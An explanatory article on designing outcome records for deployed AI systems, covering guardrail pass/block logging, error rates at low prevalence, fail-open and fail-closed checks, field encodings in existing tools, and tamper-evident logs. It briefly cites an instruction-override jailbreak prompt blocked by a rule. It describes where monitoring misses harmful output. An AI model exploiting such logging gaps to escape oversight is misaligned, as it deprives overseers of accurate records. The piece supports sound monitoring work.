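# Logging model outputs and pass or block decisions to monitor safety

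## What an outcome record is and what it is meant to show

An outcome record is the log entry for one request to a deployed AI system. It holds what the model generated, which safety checks ran, what each check decided and what the user received. The operator (the company or agency that runs the system) collects these entries, sometimes millions of them, to judge how safely the system behaves in ordinary use.

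Operators need such records because testing before release cannot show everything a model will do in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) that most of these tests are run in controlled settings, and that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Customers also ask things that no tester thought of.

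Many operators therefore add a guardrail, a separate check that passes or blocks requests to the model or its responses. The check is often a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Guardrails sometimes pass harmful text and block harmless text. Much of the trouble with outcome records arises because a mistaken pass looks the same in the log as a correct one.

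### The path of a request

Suppose a customer asks an electronics retailer's support assistant what to do about a swollen laptop battery. An input check first scores the request and either rejects it or passes it to the model. The model then generates a completion, meaning its text reply or, for an agent that operates other software, its action. An output check scores the completion. If the score is below the blocking threshold, the application delivers the reply; otherwise the customer sees a stock message. Days or weeks later, a staff reviewer or a grader (a language model or classifier that labels recorded responses) may examine the stored exchange, or a complaint from the customer may prompt a review.

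Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* documents most of this path for Azure OpenAI, the company's cloud service for running OpenAI's models. If the filter blocks a prompt, the call returns an error, HTTP status 400, and no completion. If the filter blocks a completion, the call succeeds, but a field named finish_reason reads "content_filter". For a completion that passes, the field reads "stop" if generation finished or "length" if it reached the size limit. Neither value indicates whether the answer is good, and advice to puncture the battery would get "stop" like any other finished answer that passed the filter.

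A logged pass or block can also be misleading. In streaming mode, the service sends text to the user in segments and stops if the filter detects a problem, so a customer may already have read part of a response that the log records as blocked. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through without it. The response then has a normal finish_reason, and only an error message in a separate field shows that it wasn't checked, so an operator who counts only finish_reason values will count it as passed.

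Some systems deliberately leave some outputs unchecked. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a classifier called Jev in a tiered system that blocks the requests with the highest risk scores, answers those with the lowest scores without reviewing the response, and checks the output only for requests in the middle band. Responses that count as the model's own refusals also skip the output check. A delivered response in such a system may have passed an output check or never gone through one.

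Agents add more points where a check can run. Microsoft lists four for its agent service: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. If the operator never configured a check on the tool call or the tool's response, harmful content can get through there, whatever is recorded for the final output. Some systems therefore log a decision at every stage, including passes. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes one such system.

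### Completion, decision, label and harm

Logs tend to conflate four things that do not always match. The completion is what the model produced, and the decision is what a check did with it. The outcome label records how the request turned out, and in the most important cases it comes from someone who reviews the response afterwards. The fourth is real-world harm to a person, which may or may not occur.

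The battery question shows how much they can differ. Suppose the model advises the customer to prise the casing open. The completion finishes normally, and the output check passes it because it was built to catch hate speech and threats. A grader labels the reply "helpful" because it is polite and specific. Three weeks later, a reviewer who knows about lithium cells labels the same reply "harmful". The customer may have burned a hand, or may have closed the window without reading to the end. The operator's records could contain all of this except what happened to the customer, which the operator learns only if the customer gets in touch.

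Even within the automatic part of the record, one event can produce several values that seem to disagree. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* includes a sample response in which the entry for code copied from public repositories has "detected" set to true, "filtered" set to false and finish_reason set to "stop". These values are consistent because the classifier found a match, the settings allowed the response through, and generation ended normally. But an analyst who counts detections will report a different number from one who counts filtered responses in the same log, and both may call theirs the number of flagged responses.

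The word "refusal" is similarly ambiguous. Strictly, a refusal is the model's own decision to decline, while a block comes from a guardrail. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the Claude API returns the stop reason "refusal" when separate classifiers intervene during streaming. In a 2025 copy of another Anthropic guide, the same value means that Claude itself refused to respond. Someone who reads only that field can't tell whether the model declined or a guardrail blocked the response. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) notes that reported safety figures add refusals and blocks together, although anyone with the stored responses can count them separately because a block replaces the model's reply with a fixed message.

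Of the four, the label comes closest to what an operator wants to know, but labels vary considerably in quality. The best available kind is a reference label, which a careful, independent reviewer assigns under a written policy defining what counts as harmful. Reviewers also make mistakes, so even a reference label can be wrong.

### Decision against truth

For now, we set that fallibility aside and assume that every response is either harmful or harmless under the policy. Each response that a guardrail checks then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the guardrail passed or blocked it.

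The examples from here on use the same invented figures for the retailer's support assistant. The assistant generates 1,000,000 responses a week, of which 2,000 are harmful, and an output guardrail checks every one. The guardrail catches 80% of the harmful responses and passes 99.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,600 (correct block) | 4,990 (false alarm) | 6,590 |
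| Passed | 400 (miss) | 993,010 (correct pass) | 993,410 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Statisticians call the four cells true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The measures monitoring teams argue about are all ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all responses that are harmful | 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2% |
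| Sensitivity | Share of harmful responses that the guardrail blocks | 1,600 / 2,000 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless responses that it passes | 993,010 / 998,000 = 99.5% |
| Block rate | Share of checked responses that it blocks | 6,590 / 1,000,000 = 0.659% |
| Precision | Share of blocked responses that are harmful | 1,600 / 6,590 ≈ 24% |
| Passed-harm rate | Share of passed responses that are harmful | 400 / 993,410 ≈ 0.04% |

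Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the first table. Sensitivity describes how the guardrail treats harmful responses, and specificity describes how it treats harmless ones. Adding more of either kind to the traffic doesn't change these measures, provided the new responses resemble the old ones. Precision and the passed-harm rate each use a single row, which includes both kinds of response, so they change when prevalence changes. The passed-harm rate is the one that matters to customers, because it describes what they are exposed to.

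The guardrail's precision of 24% is low mostly because harmful responses are rare. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so wrongly blocking just 0.5% of the harmless ones produces three times as many wrong blocks as correct ones.

The effect is strong enough to make published test results misleading when applied to live traffic. Zhou and colleagues tested their system on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. It blocked 88% of the harmful interactions and allowed 89.5% of the benign prompts, giving 176 correct blocks and 21 false alarms, a precision of 89%. At the support assistant's prevalence of 0.2%, the same two rates would give a precision below 2% and more than 100,000 false alarms a week.

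Sensitivity and specificity vary between guardrails and with the kind of harm, so a sensitivity figure from one subject area is a weak guide to sensitivity in another. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three guardrails as input filters on medical queries. Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign ones, against 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost none of the benign queries but only 46% of the harmful ones. The paper suggests that the service's training data did not adequately cover disguised medical harm.

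The two kinds of error also do not decrease together. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production guardrail for AI agents, counts turns wrongly stopped ("false blocked") and turns wrongly let through ("false approved") over 2,000 conversational turns for each configuration. One configuration made 36 false blocks and 47 false approvals, while another made 82 and 20. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is in the application.

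The support assistant's block rate of 0.659% is somewhat high compared with published figures from large deployments, though of the same general order as the higher ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer guardrail flagged 0.05% of production traffic in shadow mode, in which its decisions were not enforced. The figure for the earlier system was 0.38%. Those guardrails target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower category than everything a retailer would not want its assistant to write.

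The discussion so far has assumed that we know whether each response is harmful. The operator sees only two of the numbers in the first table, the 6,590 blocked responses and the 993,410 passed ones. The log does not record which of the blocked responses are the 1,600 harmful ones and which are the 4,990 harmless ones, or which of the passed responses are the 400 harmful ones. The operator also cannot work out the passed-harm rate from the block rate alone. Staff could read all 6,590 blocked responses in a few weeks and arrive at a fair estimate of precision. The 400 misses are much harder to find, since a reviewer picking passed responses at random would read about 2,500 of them for each harmful one.

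### What the records are for

How much the missing columns matter depends on what the operator wants to do. A report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, collects what practitioners find difficult. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026. The center held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants from industry, universities, civil society and federal agencies, and its staff reviewed 87 papers. The quotations are near-verbatim because staff worked from notes rather than recordings. The report also counts how often a theme came up, not how often the problem occurs.

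Alerting is the least demanding use of an outcome record, because the counts have to be consistent from week to week but not accurate. If blocks jump from 6,590 one week to 12,000 the next, somebody should investigate, whether the cause is an attack, a new product or a faulty update to the guardrail. Workshop participants said they needed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and that they first needed a baseline to measure the deviation from. One said it is often unclear what to do once an anomaly is found.

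Incident review requires individual records rather than rates. When the customer with the burned hand writes in, the investigator needs the complete and exact record of that case, including the text the customer received and the version of every check that ran. One participant asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" The operator can't backtrack if it left the record out of its sample or overwrote it.

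Tuning the guardrail, for instance by moving its blocking threshold, requires labelled examples of safe responses it blocked and unsafe responses it passed, and enough of them to compare settings. The log must therefore include passed responses as well as blocked ones.

A public claim needs even more evidence. Suppose the retailer announces that fewer than 1 in 2,000 of the responses customers see are harmful. This is true in the example, but it depends on the number of harmful responses that reached customers, which is 400 and which the retailer has never observed. To support the claim, the retailer would need to estimate the passed-harm rate from reference labels, state the margin of error, and publish its definition of "harmful". Even a very low block rate would not be a substitute for that estimate.

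When the law requires an operator to keep records or report incidents, the reader has reason to doubt the operator and needs evidence, beyond the operator's word, that no records are missing or altered. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Others asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship between the two as an open question.

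Two of the obstacles in the NIST report apply directly to the support assistant. The first is the shortage of ground truth, meaning labels reliable enough to check a system against. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues, who describe such labels after deployment as often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The correct label for the battery reply, for example, arrived after three weeks and required someone who knew about lithium cells. Most of the million responses in a week will never get a label of that quality.

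The other obstacle is that the records are seldom in one place. Participants complained that logging is difficult across distributed infrastructure, where different machines and services each keep their own log. The retailer might rent its model from one vendor and its guardrail from another, run the chat window on its own servers and keep complaints in a helpdesk system. To build one outcome record, it has to join entries from all four systems, and small mismatches matter when the events being counted are rare. If the guardrail's log held 800 fewer entries than the model's, the gap would be less than a tenth of a percent of traffic but twice the number of harmful responses that got past the guardrail. The missing entries might be for requests that timed out before delivery, or for responses that reached customers unchecked.

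Some harm does not fit the two-by-two table. Rao and colleagues cite Paeth and colleagues on harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". For example, the support assistant might steer customers who write in imperfect English away from refunds slightly more often than it does others. Each reply could be courteous and within policy, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have no reason to label any of them harmful.

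## Deciding what to record for each request

An operator has to choose which fields to include in its outcome records before it knows what questions it will need to answer. If the retailer's log leaves out the guardrail's version, nobody can add it three months later, when the block rate has jumped and the team wants to know whether an update caused the increase.

Here is a complete record for the battery question, with invented values.

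| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request ID | r-48213 |
| Conversation ID | c-9071, second message |
| Customer ID | u-3358 (a pseudonym) |
| Received | 1 September 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |
| Model requested | support-large |
| Model that answered | support-large-0814 |
| System-prompt version | 31 |
| Input check | Ran. Guardrail 4.2, hate-and-threats policy 7. Score 0.03, threshold 0.70. Pass, enforced |
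| Generation | Finished normally ("stop") |
| Output check | Ran. Guardrail 4.2, hate-and-threats policy 7. Score 0.12, threshold 0.70. Pass, enforced |
| Delivery | Complete, unmodified |
| Stored text | Customer's message, model's completion, text delivered |
| Probability of keeping this record | 0.01 |
| Labels added later | Grader, 3 September: "helpful". Reviewer, 22 September: "harmful" under product-safety policy 3 |

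The request ID links the entries that separate services write about one exchange. The retailer can join the guardrail vendor's log to the model vendor's only if both include this ID, and staff need it to find this record after a complaint about a burned hand. The conversation ID groups the messages of one chat. A reviewer may need the earlier message to judge the reply, and an analyst needs the ID to count chats instead of single messages.

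The version fields help the team trace a change in the numbers to a change in the system. The record holds two model names because the name in a request is often an alias, and the vendor can point it to a newer model without the retailer doing anything. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) needs its own version number because a one-line edit can change what the assistant will discuss.

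Each decision also needs the name of the policy it applied. In this record, the output check applied a policy on hate speech and threats, while the reviewer applied one on product safety, so the "pass" and the "harmful" do not contradict each other. Without the policy names, the "pass" would look like a classifier error, and the retailer might spend weeks retuning the classifier.

If the retailer records the raw score and the threshold, it can work out what a different threshold would have done without running the guardrail again. The guardrail here blocks at 0.70 and above. An analyst can find how many more responses a threshold of 0.60 would block by counting the passes that scored 0.60 or higher. The battery reply scored only 0.12, so a modestly lower threshold would not have caught it, and a policy that covers dangerous repairs would help more.

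The record should state whether a high score means safe or unsafe. In an example from *Rail Outcomes*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, a high score means safe and the code blocks anything below 0.7. Under that convention, a score of 0.12 would have led to a block. The example stores the score and threshold for both passes and blocks.

The "enforced" field shows whether a decision was applied or only logged. Operators often run a new check in shadow mode, as Uber did with *Persona Guardrail* to find legitimate requests that its specification had missed. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation for a gateway that forwards requests to models, similarly recommends setting a policy to "detect" when changing it and reviewing the results before letting it block. During such a trial, the log may show "block" for a reply that the customer received in full.

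The delivery field is the only one that records what reached the customer. It needs more values than yes and no because a check can stop a streamed reply halfway.

When the retailer stores only some responses, it needs each record's probability of being kept to estimate rates correctly. If it keeps every blocked response and a random 1 in 100 of the passed ones, the log holds 6,590 blocks and about 9,934 passes. An analyst who ignores the sampling would then calculate a block rate of 40% instead of 0.659%. A record kept with probability 0.01 represents 100 responses, so the 9,934 passes count as 993,400, which gives the correct block rate.

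Sampling, however, would record only about 4 of the week's 400 misses, and the battery reply would probably not be one of them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short fields for every request and sample only the text, which is bulky and raises questions of redaction and retention. The retailer would then at least have the decisions and versions when the complaint arrived.

### Why passes belong in the record

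SafeShield, the system of Zhou and colleagues, stores both passes and blocks. Storing only the blocks is tempting because the support assistant produces about 150 passes for every block, and nothing seems to have happened in any of those passes. SafeShield is meant for small language models that a company runs on its own machines, and it arranges existing kinds of check around four decisions.

| Decision | Question | Outcomes |
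|---|---|---|
| Admission | May this request enter the system? | Admit or reject |
| Routing | Which handling policy applies? | A route |
| Evidence | Is there enough source material to ground the answer? | Grounded or ungrounded |
| Release | May this response go to the user? | Release or block |

A rejection at admission ends the process. An "ungrounded" result at the evidence stage does not, because the model then answers without retrieved documents.

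For each decision, the system writes what Zhou and colleagues call a decision trace. The trace records the decision, the policy that governed it (a rule, a threshold or a classifier's verdict), the evidence used in the check, such as matched patterns or retrieved passages, and the outcome. It also includes the request ID, the time and execution details.

The paper shows two abbreviated log records. One is for a prompt that tells the model to ignore its instructions and explain how to make a bomb. A rule called block_instruction_override stopped the prompt at admission, so the record ends there. The other record is for a prompt that asks for the capital of France. No rule fired, so the rule field is empty, but the record lists a "safe" verdict from the moderator, the intent "general_question", the default response path and the release of the response.

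A log of blocks alone would contain nothing about the second prompt. An auditor could not tell whether the prompt had passed every check, skipped them, or gone unlogged because of a fault. Zhou and colleagues argue that letting a request continue is itself a decision, and note that a system without a release check in effect releases everything. A more practical reason to log passes is that they include all 400 of the support assistant's harmful responses that reached customers.

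The paper's experiments instead test whether it helps to connect the checks to one another. In one experiment, the system answered 200 questions from retrieved documents. The release check normally compares each answer with the passages the model used. When Zhou and colleagues withheld those passages from the release check and changed nothing else, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

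Nearly all of the loss came from blocking good answers. The release check blocked 5.5% of responses with the passages and 34.0% without them, but the released answers were about equally faithful to the documents (95.8% and 95.5%).

This result is evidence about how to organise checks, not about the value of the log. The experiment varied what information the release check had, but not what the system recorded or how anyone used the record. Zhou and colleagues also state that they did not evaluate how usable the traces are for human auditors. The 26.5-point difference therefore does not support logging passes, and the case for doing so rests on the argument above.

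The experiment gives a reason to log the input each check received. The same release check blocked 11 of the 200 responses in one condition and 68 in the other. A record of only the guardrail's version and decision would not explain the difference.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows why the decision and its enforcement need separate fields. Using 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, they let the admission check record its rejections as usual but stopped the system from acting on them. The share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, and the remaining interceptions had to come from later in the process. Counting the logged admission rejections as stopped requests would have overstated the protection considerably.

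### Outcomes that are neither pass nor block

Many requests end in a way that "pass" and "block" describe badly. The simplest case is a refusal by the model, where generation finishes normally and the output check finds nothing to block. Refusals can also be miscounted as blocks. Zhou and colleagues report that a Qwen model with no guardrail "blocked" 69.0% of harmful prompts, meaning that it refused them.

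Truncation occurs when an answer reaches the size limit and is cut off. If the reply about the battery ends just before the warning not to puncture it, the omission is unsafe, but a check for harmful text will not detect it. A timeout occurs when the model or a check takes too long. The customer may get an error message, nothing, or an answer that arrives after the chat window has closed, so the log entry for a timeout also needs a delivery status.

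A check can also rewrite an answer before delivering it, for example by removing another customer's phone number. Or the system may send the request to a different model, and then the record has to include which model answered, or the team will attribute one model's behaviour to another. Routing within a single system can also change the answer. When a request suggests a risk of self-harm, SafeShield adds a handling instruction for the model, so the user gets a different reply even though no check has blocked anything.

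Checks can also fail to run. A system "fails closed" if it withholds traffic it could not check, and "fails open" if it lets that traffic through. For most model providers, Redpanda's gateway fails closed, returning an HTTP 502 error instead of forwarding the request when it can't complete a guardrail evaluation. Azure OpenAI's content filter, described earlier, fails open.

### How existing tools encode these outcomes

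NeMo Guardrails runs its checks, called "rails", on either LLMRails, the default engine, or IORails, a newer engine still in early release. According to NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails*, a check returns PASSED, MODIFIED or BLOCKED. MODIFIED allows for rewritten text, but none of the three results means exactly what its name suggests.

If an application asks the IORails engine to check an output but the messages contain no assistant text, IORails skips the check and returns PASSED. NVIDIA therefore advises applications that need a real check to confirm first that the text isn't empty. These check calls also leave out the rails for an agent's tool calls, so a PASSED result for an agent covers only its input and output text.

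The MODIFIED status also doesn't cover every rewrite. When one call checks both the customer's message and the reply, and a rail rewrites only the customer's message, the status is PASSED because it refers to the reply. NVIDIA also states that rewrites are not applied to streamed output, so a logged decision to transform a streamed answer doesn't prove that the customer received the new version.

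On IORails, BLOCKED also covers rails that failed to execute. In those cases, the accompanying message is an internal-error notice instead of the standard refusal, but NVIDIA warns against matching on message text. NVIDIA's *Logging and Debugging Guardrails Generated Responses* describes a better field, a value named "failed" in the detailed log that distinguishes a broken rail from a policy block. An operator who wants to tell outages from attacks has to store that value too.

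The separate NeMo Platform offers less detail. NVIDIA's *Running Checks with Guardrails* describes an endpoint whose status is either "success" or "blocked", with no value for a rewritten message. The endpoint also identifies the rail responsible for a block.

NVIDIA's *Span Reference* explains that in the library's traces on the IORails engine, a field named rail.stop is set to true when a rail blocks and is absent when the rail passes. A search for rail.stop = false will therefore find no passes. To count passes, an analyst needs to count the rails that ran and don't have the field. The library's synchronous check command produces no trace on this engine, so a team that uses it will have no record of the decisions unless it logs them itself.

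By default, IORails traces omit prompts and completions because these can be sensitive, so a reviewer has no text to read. With content capture on, the top-level entry for a blocked request holds the refusal message that the user saw, and the entry for the model call holds the model's original text. An export of only the top-level entries therefore leaves out the text that reviewers need to judge whether a block was correct. The IORails reference also lists no field for a score, a threshold or a policy version, so the operator has to add these.

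OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation such as a call to a model. Its "semantic conventions" fix the names of the fields so that different tools can read them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers several fields of the record above, including the requested model, the model that responded, the finish reasons, and an error type with values such as "timeout". Recording message text is opt-in.

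Some of these fields are easy to misread. A difference between the requested and returned model names may indicate rerouting, but it may also be an alias and its exact version, as in the conventions' examples of "gpt-4" for the request and "gpt-4-0613" for the response. If the application itself sends the question to a second model, each call will have matching names and the reroute will show only in the sequence of calls. For finish reasons, OpenTelemetry's Python code lists "content_filter", "error", "length", "stop" and "tool_calls", with no separate value for refusals, though it accepts any other string. The Claude API has the value "refusal", but as noted earlier, it can come from a separate classifier.

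There is no standard field for the guardrail's decision. OpenTelemetry's list of field names, *Gen AI*, has fields for a grader's label and explanation but none for whether a guardrail passed or blocked the text. Microsoft's own record, which is not an OpenTelemetry convention, holds the type of content checked, the decision and its reason, the versions of the guardrail and the policy, and a flag for modified content. Microsoft recommends giving each check a separate span under the operation it protects, so a model call with three chained checks has three decisions attached to it. This format comes closest to the record for the battery question, though an operator would still have to add the threshold, the delivery status and the sampling probability.

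The OpenTelemetry conventions are also still changing. The project has moved them to their own repository, according to a notice on the old page (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a vendor's blog post, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the conventions were still marked "Development" in the new repository and had no official release there.

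Before the move, OpenTelemetry told makers of existing tools to keep emitting the old version by default, so two services at one company may use different names for the same field. For instance, the model provider field changed from gen_ai.system to gen_ai.provider.name, and a search for the new name will miss entries from older tools. The retailer would benefit from storing the version of the conventions with each record.

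OpenTelemetry recommends making the operation, provider, requested model and server available when a span begins, so that software can use them to decide whether to keep the span. None of these fields indicates whether a guardrail will later block the response, so a retailer that wants to keep every blocked response and 1 in 100 of those that pass has to decide which to keep after the request has finished.

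The table below shows what happens to each outcome in a log with a single pass-or-block field.

| Outcome | Where existing tools put it | In a single field |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | "refusal" in the Claude API, which classifiers can also trigger | Pass |
| The answer hits the size limit | Finish reason "length" | Pass |
| The model call times out | Error type "timeout" | Missing, or pass |
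| A check rewrites the answer | MODIFIED in NeMo Guardrails | Pass |
| Another model answers | Two model names that differ, if the provider reroutes | Pass |
| A check fails and the answer is withheld | BLOCKED with an error notice in IORails | Block |
| A check fails and the answer goes out | Normal finish reason and a separate error field in Azure OpenAI | Pass |
| There is nothing to check | PASSED in IORails | Pass |

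Failed checks distort the statistics the most. Suppose the support assistant's output check is down for a tenth of the week's traffic, or 100,000 responses with the usual mix of harmful and harmless. If the system fails open and logs these as passes, the number of blocks falls from 6,590 to 5,931, which on a chart looks like slightly less harmful traffic. But all 200 harmful responses in the unchecked traffic have reached users. Adding the 360 that the check missed in the rest of the traffic gives 560 harmful responses, 40% more than usual.

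If the system fails closed and logs the same responses as blocks, the count rises to 105,931 and the team looks for an attack. A separate field for "check did not run" would prevent the confusion in both cases. The log would then show 5,931 blocks among 900,000 checked responses, which is the normal rate of 0.659%, and 100,000 unchecked responses.

### Requests, conversations or people

Even with a complete record, the block rate depends on whether you count requests or conversations. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 requests in 50,000 conversations in one day. The only blocked requests come from 100 people, who each try ten times in a single conversation to get a request past the input check. The block rate is 1% if you count requests (1,000 of 100,000) and 0.2% if you count conversations with at least one block (100 of 50,000).

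Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The request count is useful for measuring the guardrail's workload and spotting a flood of automated attempts. To find out how many customers ran into a block, the retailer should count conversations, or people if one person may open several chats. Reports should state the unit of a block rate, because one company's 1% and another's 0.2% may describe identical traffic.

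The choice matters even more when people keep trying until something works. Suppose the 100 people all want the same dangerous instructions, and each succeeds on the tenth attempt. The guardrail has blocked 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 90%, but it hasn't stopped any of the conversations from producing the instructions.

Logging software can change the unit being counted without anyone deciding to change it. According to NVIDIA, IORails creates one request entry for every call to the library. An application that checks a customer's message in one call and generates the answer in another will log two requests for one message, which can halve the apparent block rate. Counting each decision can instead raise the figure. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* allows several findings for a single check, each with its own risk category, score and policy. If findings are later counted as blocks,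 one abusive message could add three to the total.

Counting by conversation also depends on an ID that may be missing. The OpenTelemetry conventions require a conversation ID only when one is available, and they leave it to developers who manage the chat history themselves to add it. The product's design also determines what counts as one conversation. If the retailer's chat window opened a new conversation after every block, the same 100 people would produce 1,000 blocked conversations out of 50,900. The rate would be about 2% instead of 0.2%, even though people typed the same messages and the guardrail made the same decisions.

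## Keeping the records complete, intact and lawful

An outsider, such as a regulator or an injured customer's lawyer, needs more than the operator's word that an outcome log is complete and unaltered. The operator also needs a legal right to keep the log's contents. These requirements conflict because the text a reviewer needs is often the text a customer most wants deleted.

### Finding the missing records

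Reading a log doesn't reveal its gaps, so the retailer needs a second count of the week's responses from a system that doesn't depend on the logging software. The gateway that forwards the requests can usually supply one, and the model vendor's bill can supply another.

Suppose the gateway counted 1,000,000 responses and the log holds 993,000. The 7,000 missing records outnumber all 6,590 blocks. If the records went missing at random, the loss would do little harm, because the log would hold about 6,544 blocks and the block rate would still be 0.659%. But losses often follow a pattern. If the software that blocks a response shuts the process down before the logger records it, the missing records could include every block, and the retailer would see no blocks in that week's log.

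An analyst with only the log and the gateway's count can't tell which of these happened. With 6,544 logged blocks and 7,000 missing records, the true number of blocks could be anything from 6,544 to 13,544, a block rate between 0.65% and 1.35%. The retailer should either report that range or find the missing records.

The retailer should match the two lists by request ID, looking for IDs that appear in only one list and IDs that appear twice. Comparing totals is too crude, because if a network fault loses 7,000 entries and a retry writes another 7,000 twice, the totals still agree. Sorting the missing records by time, server and software version helps show why they are missing. If they all come from one server during the same 20 minutes, that server probably crashed. But if they are spread over the whole week and all belong to streamed replies, the logger probably has a fault that will keep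 losing streamed replies.

The gateway and the vendor must also count the same thing. A request that the input check rejects reaches the gateway but never the model, so the vendor's count should be lower. One request can return several completions, so a count of requests can differ from a count of completions. The OpenTelemetry conventions include a field for the number of completions requested.

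A vendor that charges by the token (a word or part of a word) might not state the number of responses on its bill. The conventions recommend recording the number of input and output tokens for every call, so the retailer can add these up and compare the totals with the bill. If the log accounts for 99.3% of the billed output tokens, about 0.7% of the output is missing from the log, though the number of missing responses depends on their length.

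The retailer can also send test requests and check that each one appears in the log, marking them so that analysts can leave them out of the rates. It needs to send a fair number, because if the log randomly loses 0.7% of requests, there is about an even chance that 100 test requests would all appear, while 1,000 would almost certainly reveal the loss.

The sampled text needs a separate check. If the retailer samples 1 in 100 passed responses, it should have about 9,934 texts a week. The number will vary by chance, but should fall between roughly 9,740 and 10,130 in 95 weeks out of 100. A week with only 9,200 texts suggests that something is discarding text after sampling.

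### Detecting later changes

Even a complete log is weak evidence if the operator can edit it unnoticed. After the complaint about the battery reply, an employee might change the reviewer's label from "harmful" to "helpful" or delete the record. The retailer can restrict who has write access, but an outsider would have to trust that it had done so. Tamper evidence means arranging the records so that an outsider can detect a change without trusting the retailer.

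The simplest measure is to have the software number records consecutively as it writes them. If someone deletes record 48,213, the numbering jumps from 48,212 to 48,214. Editing a record leaves no gap, however, and anyone who can delete a record may also be able to renumber the rest.

A hash chain makes edits detectable as well. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. With the widely used function SHA-256, the digest has 256 bits. The same input always gives the same digest, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. For each new record, the logging software joins the record to the previous digest and hashes the result:

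h(n) = H( h(n−1) ‖ r(n) )

Here r(n) is the nth record, h(n) is its digest, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0). Each digest depends on every record before it. If the employee edits record 48,213, the digest stored beside it no longer matches. Correcting that digest makes the next one wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

An employee who can rewrite the whole log can hide a change by recalculating every later digest so that the chain is consistent again. This takes a computer seconds for a million records.

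To prevent this, the retailer can regularly send the latest digest and record number to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. The recipient can't read any customer data from the digest. In a dispute, the auditor recalculates the chain up to that record number and compares the result with the digest it received. If anyone has since edited, deleted or inserted a record before that point, the two will differ.

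Records written since the last digest was sent can still be altered. If the retailer sends a digest each midnight, an employee has almost ten hours to rewrite the record of a reply delivered at 14:02. The retailer must also add later labels as new entries that refer to the original record. If staff instead write the reviewer's label of 22 September into the record of 1 September, a legitimate update will look like tampering.

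An auditor may need to verify a single record without seeing other customers' records. The retailer can make this possible with a Merkle tree, which it builds by hashing each record, then repeatedly hashing the digests in pairs until one remains. With a million records, the auditor needs the battery record and about 20 digests to confirm that the record is in the set that produced the final digest.

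All this proves only that the records haven't changed since the digest went out. If the connection dropped halfway through a reply and the application still wrote "delivery complete", the chain preserves that mistake, just as it would preserve a deliberately false entry.

An unbroken chain also does not prove that the software logged every event. If the logger writes nothing for a response, that response never gets a number, so the sequence has no gap. The retailer can have the gateway assign the number when a request arrives, so that a later logging failure leaves a gap, but a request that bypasses the gateway still leaves none. The outsider therefore needs the reconciliation as well as the chain, preferably with at least one count from a separate company, such as the model vendor.

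### Privacy and what remains measurable

A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how to review system logs "in a privacy preserving manner". Removing names is not enough, because timestamps and activity details can identify a user even when the user's identifier reveals nothing, a warning Rao and colleagues cite from Chan and colleagues. For example, the record of the battery question contains a pseudonym, an exact time and, in the text, a faulty product. Someone with access to the retailer's sales records might well work out who the customer is.

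The most cautious choice is to store no text. OpenTelemetry makes text capture opt-in and warns that messages and responses are likely to contain personal data. Without the text, the retailer can still count blocks but can't estimate its passed-harm rate from the log. OpenTelemetry's conventions also allow tools to shorten stored messages. If a tool cuts off the end of a long reply, a reviewer may wrongly conclude that the reply lacked a safety warning.

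Redaction, the removal of personal details from stored text, leaves most replies readable but can remove the evidence of harm. If the assistant gives a customer somebody else's phone number and the stored reply shows only a marker in its place, a reviewer can't tell whether the number was the customer's own. The retailer could compare the number with the customer's account before redacting it and record only whether they match.

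Access control leaves the log intact but limits who can label it. If only the privacy team may open conversations, the reviewer who knows about lithium cells won't see the battery reply. Rao and colleagues quote Pratt and Tanjaya, who say that a company cannot legally share personal data in activity logs with outside reviewers without consent, and that its privacy promises to business customers may also block sharing.

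Reviewers can only review text until it is deleted. The reviewer labelled the battery reply after 21 days. If the retailer had deleted text after 14 days, the reviewer would have had nothing to read, and the grader's "helpful" would have remained the only label. Chats that customers delete themselves are also unavailable for later review, and those customers may differ from the rest.

Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the operator retains none of their text. The operator can still run its guardrail on their traffic as it passes through and, if the contract allows, keep the decision and score. The block rate can then cover all traffic, although nobody can later check the decisions on these customers' traffic.

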